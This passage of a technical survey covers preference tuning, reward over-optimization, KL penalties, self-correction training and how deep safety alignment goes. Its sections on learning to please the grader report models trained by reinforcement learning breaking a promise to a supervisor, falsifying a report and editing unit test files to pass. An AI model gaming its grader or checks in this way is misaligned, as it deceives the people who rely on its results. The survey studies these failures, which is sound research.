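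Even that version could explain only a small part of the improvement in Pan and colleagues' setting. DPO with 10% on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval score by 26.7 points over the original SFT model. Further SFT on the strong preferred responses, which used none of the model's own prefixes, raised it by 23.1 points, or 87% as much, so good examples accounted for most of the improvement in this case. The remaining 3.6 points include any effect of the rejected responses and the new labels, as well as the prefixes.

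Developers don't always have good examples to train on. Lanchantin and colleagues raised a model's AlpacaEval score from 27.3 to 83.1 using only its own responses and a reward model. With no better responses to copy, the model could improve only because some of its own samples were better than others. Those samples would have been essential even if the model continued its own text as well as it continued anyone else's.

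The distillation experiment in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* is still the cleanest evidence about prefixes, because it changed only which model wrote them. Using the student's own prefixes improved results by a few points, much less than the differences between online and offline preference tuning in chat. But the teacher labeled every token, while a preference label covers a whole response, so the effect in preference tuning could be larger or smaller. The gain was larger on long texts, which suggests that using the model's own prefixes matters most in long reasoning and agent tasks, which the chat experiments barely tested.

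## What changes when the reward is itself learned?

Sequence-level training scored outputs with a fixed formula such as BLEU, while RLHF uses a reward model fitted to a limited set of judged responses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the resulting reward mismatch can grow during training because optimization changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

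*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible responses, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. If, for simplicity, this feature is 1 for the third response and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. On pairs of different responses sampled from this model, the reward is higher for the better one 92% of the time, because the overrated third response is rare. The table shows how the ideal RLHF policy changes as the weight $\beta$ of the KL penalty falls.

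| Policy | Share of the overrated response | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, optimization mostly moves probability from the second response to the first, better response. Stronger optimization moves probability to the third, so quality drops below its starting level while the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this *reward over-optimization*.

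### Fixed metrics could mislead too

How well BLEU measures quality can change even though its formula is fixed. A metric may track human judgment well on the output of ordinary systems but badly on text optimized for that metric. The older experiments showed signs of this. MIXER trained on ROUGE-2 scored lower on BLEU than teacher forcing did, and Caccia and colleagues' ordinary model scored higher on BLEU than real news did.

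Those results were an early example of a general problem. Training can raise a score without raising the quality the score stands for, so developers need to check quality in some other way. For RLHF, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends new human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

Exposure bias research gave less warning of two problems specific to learned rewards. A perfect BLEU score practically requires reproducing the reference translation, so even extreme optimization on a training sentence leads toward something a person wrote. A reward model's highest-scoring response isn't tied to a good text in this way. A reward model can also learn faults that nobody designed into it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A developer can't find such a fault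 by reading a formula, but better data can correct it, whereas new human judgments wouldn't change BLEU.

### Quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The experiments needed too many judgments to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, instead. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller *proxy* reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

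They optimized in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in the gold score fits

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

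where $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Best-of-$n$ reaches its peak at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so quality took longer to decline. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons led to a large improvement, but training four times on the same ones didn't help. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

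The fall is more informative than the rise. Suppose the proxy score were just the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Picking responses with high proxy scores would then raise the gold score by a fixed fraction of the rise in the proxy score:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain would be real, so the gold score would rise less than expected but never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the observed fall mainly to a reward mismatch, in which the policy produces responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Their argument is indirect, since they did not test it by changing which responses the proxy was trained on.

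The experiment also leaves out errors in human judgment. It measures how far a reward model departs from its judge, which here is another reward model. People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would reproduce that mistake.

### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that offline DPO is still prone to overoptimization, even though it never samples from the policy and has no separate reward model. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

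As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fit these curves with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after the first 25% of the data. They were still in their first pass through the dataset when they began to decline, so memorizing repeated pairs can't explain it. The smallest models declined almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly declined. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't prevent the fall.

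The cause is probably different from the one in RLHF, where the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates. In DPO, the stored pairs leave the probability of other responses largely undetermined, as explained earlier. Rafailov and colleagues give an extreme case in which two labels on the same pair contradict each other. The loss can then be at its minimum even if the policy moves all its probability from both responses to one that nobody judged.

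Over-optimization can therefore occur without on-policy sampling or a separate reward model. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule connecting the number of comparisons to the amount of optimization a reward model can withstand. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified setting, in which the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If developers have $M$ comparisons and the policy moves a KL divergence of $K$ from the reference model, its average quality can rise by at most

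$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The part with $M$ arises because the comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the quality of any others. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the average, so even a perfect algorithm couldn't gain more than this with $N = 2M$. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model can't raise this limit and risks over-optimization. Collecting more data raises the limit very slowly. Ignoring constants, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need $1{,}000^4$, or a trillion, to double it.

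Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 labels, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. On new prompts, they used each proxy to select the best of up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest gold score it reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

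These experiments used no human judges, and they selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy. Best-of-8,192 sampling corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 8 from the reference model. Training can move a policy further and may expose errors that no sample from the reference model would reveal.

### Why the KL penalty is weak, and what a stronger one can do

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near responses that the reward model can score reliably. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had about the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

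Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the penalty is too weak because it measures the wrong thing. Their preferred measure of how far a policy strays is its average probability ratio:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The number $C(\pi)$ limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. If the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses is $\varepsilon$, its average error on the policy's responses is at most $\sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon}$.

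Suppose a reward model is exactly right except for one response, which it overrates by 1 point and which the reference model writes once in 10,000 times. Its mean squared error is 0.0001. If the policy writes that response 10% of the time, the mean squared error rises to 0.1, a thousand times larger. The KL divergence is only 0.60, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the KL penalty is 0.06, less than the 0.1 points of undeserved reward the policy gains. But $C(\pi)$ is about 101, so a penalty of $\beta\, C(\pi)$ would be about 10 points, far more than the gain.

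The two penalties also allow very different ideal policies. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, then, up to constant factors, a response can become at most

$$e^{R/\beta} \ \text{ times as probable under KL}, \qquad 1 + \frac{R}{\beta} \ \text{ times under the stronger penalty}$$

With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

Huang and colleagues build the stronger penalty into DPO by changing one expression. Where DPO uses $\log \rho$, with $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, their method, χPO, uses $\rho + \log \rho$. For a response that has become 1,000 times as probable, this replaces 6.9 with 1,006.9. They prove that, with $n$ preference pairs and a suitable $\beta$, the tuned policy falls short of any other policy $\pi^*$ by at most an amount proportional to

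$$\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)}{n}}$$

DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding an SFT term to DPO isn't enough in general to obtain their guarantee, although adding one prevented the fall in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

The guarantee assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy and that its implicit rewards stay within known limits. It also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best $\beta$ depends on quantities that a developer doesn't know. More fundamentally, the guarantee is weak for good responses that the reference model rarely writes. A penalty based on probability discourages rare responses whether they are excellent or overrated.

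Comparing separately trained reward models can reveal some of their errors, because if they score the same response differently, at least some of the scores must be wrong. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that combining several models reduces overoptimization. It doesn't eliminate it, since models trained on the same comparisons may make the same mistakes.

### Fresh judgments on the current model's responses

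DAgger collects expert labels in the situations that a learner reaches. Applied to the reward, the same idea means asking people to judge what the current policy writes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one such loop, adapted from earlier work by Christiano and colleagues:

1. Sample up to 200 runs from the current policy and add them to a pool that also contains runs from a trusted reference policy.
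2. Form all possible pairs, and have several reward models predict which run in each pair is better.
3. Collect preferences for the pairs on which the predictions vary most.
4. Retrain the reward models on all the preferences collected so far, train the policy on the new reward, and return to step 1.

As in DAgger, the training data keeps old labels and adds new ones from runs of the current policy. But these labels only rank complete runs, so collecting them keeps the learned reward accurate without teaching the policy how to correct an error.

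Gao and colleagues' formula gives a prediction of how much this helps. Suppose training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b \log d) + b\,d \log k$$

The last term is the benefit of refreshing. Going from one reward model to two adds $0.69\,bd$, and going from two to four adds the same amount again. Refreshing does not reduce the losses that enter through $a$, which Gao and colleagues associate with noise.

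Simulations with a gold model are broadly consistent with this prediction. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimization decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, though it left the policy less room to improve. It may have worked because restarting discards any bad behavior the policy learned from an earlier reward model.

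Chi and colleagues' distillation experiment also showed the value of a reward model that keeps learning. But their discriminator got new labels for free, while collecting human preferences takes time and money in every round. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a cheaper substitute that updates the reward model using the policy's hidden states, which differ noticeably between over-optimized and normal responses. Those states can show that the policy has changed, but people still have to decide whether the change is good.

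### Learning to please the grader

A policy can learn the wrong goal even from a reward that is accurate on every response in training. On those responses, trying to do what the user wants and trying to score well lead to the same behavior, so the reward can't favor one goal over the other. The behavior differs only when what scores well conflicts with what the user wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants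 honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that swap these preferences. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so neither copy could simply imitate an example.

In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

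| Checkpoint | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The influence of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. There was a similar change in a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, and in harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the effect on coding style changed much less. This suggests that the growth isn't simply due to later checkpoints absorbing documents better.

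The evidence is limited to one training run and mostly to short programming tasks, and fine-tuning on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The run shows that this tendency can grow during reinforcement learning, but it focused on capabilities, so it doesn't show how often preference tuning has the same effect. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which they thought their own models could not do.

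Using fixed checks as the reward doesn't prevent a model from learning to exploit them. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained with unit tests as the reward. This version had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. On one choice of coding style, the grader's supposed preference shifted its behavior by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

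Better prefix matching doesn't address this failure, because reinforcement learning already trains the policy on its own prefixes. Fresh judgments help only if they include cases where the response that pleases the grader differs from the one that serves the user. Even then, a policy that correctly predicts the new judgments can earn a high reward without changing what it pursues.

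## Can preference tuning teach a model to recover from its own mistakes?

Early exposure bias researchers hoped that a model trained on its own text would learn to correct itself. Preference tuning can teach self-correction, but it rarely does by default. A score for a whole response is the same whether the model was right from the start or repaired a mistake. The methods that work include mistakes in training and reward what the model does after them.

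Repairs are also rare in ordinary samples. If a model makes a mistake in 40% of its responses and repairs 5% of those, only 2% of its responses contain a repair that a reward could reinforce. If training cuts the share with mistakes to 10% and the repair rate stays the same, only 0.5% contain one. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) describes this scarcity as a limit on what outcome rewards can teach vision-language models.

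More detailed feedback can identify the faulty step. In *InT* (2026), the model compares its attempt with a reference solution, finds its first wrong step and writes a replacement. Every step before the replacement is correct, so the replacement shows how to avoid the mistake but not how to continue after making it.

### Why recorded corrections were not enough

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, studied the simplest form of self-correction at Google DeepMind. A model solves a mathematics problem, is told that its solution might contain an error but not whether it does, and writes a second attempt. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% on the second attempt because it changed many correct answers to wrong ones.

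The obvious remedy is SFT on examples of successful corrections. Kumar and colleagues collected these in two ways. For STaR, they had the model make two attempts and kept the cases where it turned a wrong answer into a right one. For Pair-SFT, they paired a wrong answer with a right one from a separate sample. They also tried adding pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model not to change correct answers. The last two columns of the table are shares of all problems.

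| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe (their method) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

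Part of the trouble with SFT was a prefix mismatch. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting the original model's first attempts but worse at correcting its own. Similarly, in a programming test, Pair-SFT was almost as good as SCoRe at repairing another model's programs (59.8% against 60.6%). But when the models revised their own programs, Pair-SFT's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while SCoRe's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

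Fresh samples fix the mismatch but leave another problem, which Kumar and colleagues call behavior collapse. The model learns to write the best first answer it can and then change little or nothing. When they ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's own pairs of attempts, both attempts improved, but the improvement from the first to the second did not grow. On the training problems, repeating a good first answer receives as much reward as correcting a bad one, so the reward does not favor learning to correct mistakes.

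### How SCoRe rewards a repair

SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, works against the collapse in two stages:

1. Reward only the second attempt, and use a strong KL penalty to keep first attempts close to the original model's. The first attempts stay flawed, so the model can earn more only by improving on them.
2. Reward both attempts, and add a bonus to the second for progress.

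Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the second stage, the reward for the second attempt is

$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

With $\alpha = 2$, for example, the second attempt earns a reward of 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Adding the first attempt's reward gives a total of 3 for a correction and 2 for being right twice, so a model could in principle get more total reward by deliberately answering wrongly and then correcting itself. Kumar and colleagues' results show no sign of this, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

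Before SCoRe training, the model's reported accuracy fell by 11.2 points between its first and second attempts. After training, it rose by 4.4 points, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of those, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. That split somewhat understates the improvement in correcting mistakes, because the trained model got fewer first attempts wrong. It corrected 14.5% of those wrong attempts, compared with about 10% before training. The programming results are better evidence that the model learned to correct mistakes, since corrections rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of all problems.

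Reinforcement learning on single attempts reached 61.8% on the mathematics problems, 2.6 points below the accuracy of the second attempt. Both stages contributed, since final accuracy fell to 61.4% without the first stage and to 62.6% without the bonus. Replacing reinforcement learning with STaR in the second stage lowered it to 58.4%.

SCoRe's reward comes from checking answers, so these results don't show that human preferences could teach a model to correct itself. A reward model might give a high score to a response that only looks like a correction, such as an apology followed by a confident restatement, and the bonus would then reinforce that behavior.

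### Noticing a mistake

To correct itself reliably, a model has to tell its wrong answers from its right ones. Several successors to SCoRe train this judgment explicitly. In *PAG* (2025), the model first judges its own answer and revises it only if the judgment is negative, which removes the need for two training stages. *S²R* (2025) starts with SFT on sequences that contain the model's own failed attempts, a recognition of the error after each one, and a correct solution at the end. It then strengthens this behavior with reinforcement learning.

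Models can correct some of their own mistakes without being tuned to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often miss errors in their own output that they correct in text from elsewhere, and that they make more corrections when made to continue with "But" or "However". Asking a model to review its answer also helps on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found consistent gains where the model could check explicit constraints, revisit complex reasoning or weigh competing strategies in a word game.

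*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses DPO to train models to correct a wrong reasoning step. Both responses in a pair continue from the same wrong step. The preferred one flags the error and gives the correct step, while the rejected one continues without acknowledging it. The labels therefore show which continuation is better after an error. The gains were small, averaging 1.1 points on competition mathematics and 0.7 on school arithmetic across seven models. An initial stage of DPO, which only taught the models to prefer correct steps to wrong ones, had already produced 0.9 and 0.3 of those points. All seven models also trained on the same recorded errors, which Kumar and colleagues' results suggest is a disadvantage.

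Flagging more errors doesn't guarantee better answers. In the same study, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with S²R flagged 54.6% of its wrong steps but solved 48.7% of the competition problems, compared with 50.4% for the original model. The version trained with DPO flagged 33.2% of its wrong steps and solved 51.0% of the problems.

A model also has to judge objections from others. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) asked two models 327 questions and challenged their answers with arguments, some right and some wrong, from 17 challengers. They then trained the models to argue against their own answers, judge whether the argument was sound and answer again, rewarding correct answers and correct judgments.

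| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong challenge | Reached the right answer after a right challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 88.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B, before training | 25.1% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B, after training | 89.5% | 55.4% |

Before training, the models gave way to almost any argument. Afterward they held firm far more often, but they also accepted barely half of the valid corrections. Multiplying the odds in the two columns separates better judgment from mere stubbornness, because a model that ignored who was right would score exactly 1. For the trained Qwen model the product is

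$$\frac{0.889}{0.111} \times \frac{0.533}{0.467} \approx 9.1$$

compared with 6.0 before training. Gemma's rose from 4.6 to 10.6. Judgment did improve, then, but much of the change was a general shift toward holding firm, which is a drawback when the mistake is the model's own.

Abbasloo and Cheng also trained both models, Qwen and Gemma, with SCoRe. This improved their first answers, but the models got no better at handling challenges. Excluding the gain from better first answers, SCoRe changed accuracy under challenge by −1.3 points for Qwen and +0.2 for Gemma, while the new method raised it by 11.1 and 14.8 points. Learning to revise an answer on request evidently doesn't teach a model to tell whether an objection is sound.

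### When the mistake is in an earlier reply

In a conversation, a model's earlier replies affect it twice. They stay in the prefix, and they influence what the user writes next.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how well models perform when a user reveals a task gradually. They split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. For example, the user first asks when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. Across six kinds of task, 15 models scored on average 39% lower than when they received the full instruction at once.

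Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times. The 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models often answered before they had enough information, then relied too heavily on that answer. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were affected at least as much as the others. All the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

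A further test measured the effect of the earlier conversation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one message and 59.1 when they arrived one at a time. It scored 76.6 when the user ended the gradual conversation by restating everything. Since that last message contained all the information, the 14-point gap from the single-message score reflects the influence of the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers.

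Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the losses to models misreading what users want, not to a lack of ability. The explanations are compatible, since a model that misreads the user's intention puts its wrong guess into the prefix.

### Training on the model's own conversations

The usual way to apply preference tuning to conversations is to take recorded ones, treat everything before the last reply as a fixed prompt and train only on that reply. The model then learns to continue histories that it didn't help to write. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, trace this problem to the same work on imitation learning that produced DAgger. Their method, REFUEL, repeats these steps:

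1. Let the current model converse with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. Have the model write two alternative replies at that turn, and continue both conversations to the end.
3. Score each complete conversation with a reward model.
4. Train the model so that the relative probability of the two replies matches the difference in score.

The loss for the last step is

$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\big[g(y) - g(y')\big] - \big[R - R'\big]\Big)^2$$

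where $g$ is the change in a reply's log-probability since the last round, $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of the two conversations, and $\eta$ controls the size of the update. The conversations are identical up to the chosen turn, so the difference in score is an unbiased estimate of how much better one reply is than the other for everything that follows. A single score for a whole conversation thus becomes feedback on one reply.

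Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B this way, with Llama-3.1-70B simulating the user. GPT-4 then compared the resulting conversations with those of the original 8B model. The table gives win rates by turn. REBEL is an older method with the same loss. The version shown also samples new replies at random turns and continues each conversation to the end, but it starts from recorded histories.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
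|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored last replies | 51.2 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| REBEL, recorded histories | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, own histories | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

REBEL and REFUEL differ mainly in who wrote the conversation history, so comparing them gives unusually direct evidence about prefixes in preference tuning. REFUEL's win rate was 3 points lower than REBEL's at the first turn, where no earlier replies exist, and 4 to 6 points higher from the third turn on. Exposure bias would produce this pattern. With 500 test conversations, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single difference. REFUEL also had a higher win rate than the 70B model at the last two turns, though not on average.

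The theoretical guarantee again depends on coverage. With enough rounds of training, REFUEL falls short of another policy $\pi^*$ by at most an amount proportional to

$$H\sqrt{C_s\, C_y\, \varepsilon}$$

where $H$ is the number of turns and $\varepsilon$ the average squared error in predicting which reply is better and by how much. $C_s$ and $C_y$ are the coverage constants for conversations and for single replies. The guarantee is empty if a good policy would have conversations that the current model never has.

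REFUEL teaches a model to converse well given its own earlier replies, and this may include recovering from mistakes. The win rates don't show whether the model got better at recovering from mistakes or at avoiding them.

### Recovery in safety training

Training on a model's own text can miss mistakes that are rare but serious. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of a response, so a model that began a harmful answer was likely to continue it. Neither SFT nor RLHF naturally corrects this. People don't write SFT examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. In RLHF, a policy that almost always opens with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so training rarely rewards or penalizes what follows one.

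Qi and colleagues repaired the weakness by adding the missing prefixes. They took a harmful request $x$, a harmful response $h$ and a refusal $r$, and minimized

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

where $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful response. Half the time $k$ was zero, which is ordinary safety training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, mixed with its own original answers to harmless requests so that it would stay useful.

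When a response began with 5 harmful tokens, the share of harmful outcomes fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 harmful tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. On the same benchmark, the success rates of two other kinds of attack fell from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. Usefulness dropped slightly, with the win rate against a standard baseline falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The repaired model also kept its safety better during later fine-tuning on harmless data, but deliberate fine-tuning on harmful examples could still make it unsafe.

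Like scheduled sampling, this method trains a model on flawed prefixes, but it avoids stale labels because a refusal is the right continuation after any part of a harmful answer. This may also explain why recorded mistakes worked here but not in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, where each mathematical error needed its own correction.

Reinforcement learning can train a model on supplied mistakes without giving it a written response to imitate. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) started some of a model's reasoning with a flawed passage from another model, let it continue, and rewarded only the final response. They trained the model only on the tokens it wrote itself. The supplied reasoning was unsafe for harmful requests and too cautious for harmless ones, so a model that learned to refuse everything would lose reward.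 Safety scores averaged 12.3 points higher on openly harmful requests and 21.0 points higher on disguised ones than with the same reinforcement learning without flawed openings. Helpfulness on harmless requests was 7.8 points higher, and mathematical ability did not decline. The gains extended to tests that supplied no flawed reasoning.

DPO can also affect later parts of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. That figure is based on the probabilities the models assigned to stored responses, but the models also resisted attacks better when the response had already begun badly.

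Another approach lets the model discard its mistake. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) uses SFT and then DPO to teach a model to write a special marker when its response becomes unsafe, then start again. The user sees only the new response, but the abandoned text stays in the model's prefix and can help it avoid repeating the mistake. Restarting wastes a lot of text when the problem appears late in a long response, so *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model name the type of violation and indicate how far back to go. Both methods depend on the model detecting the problem.
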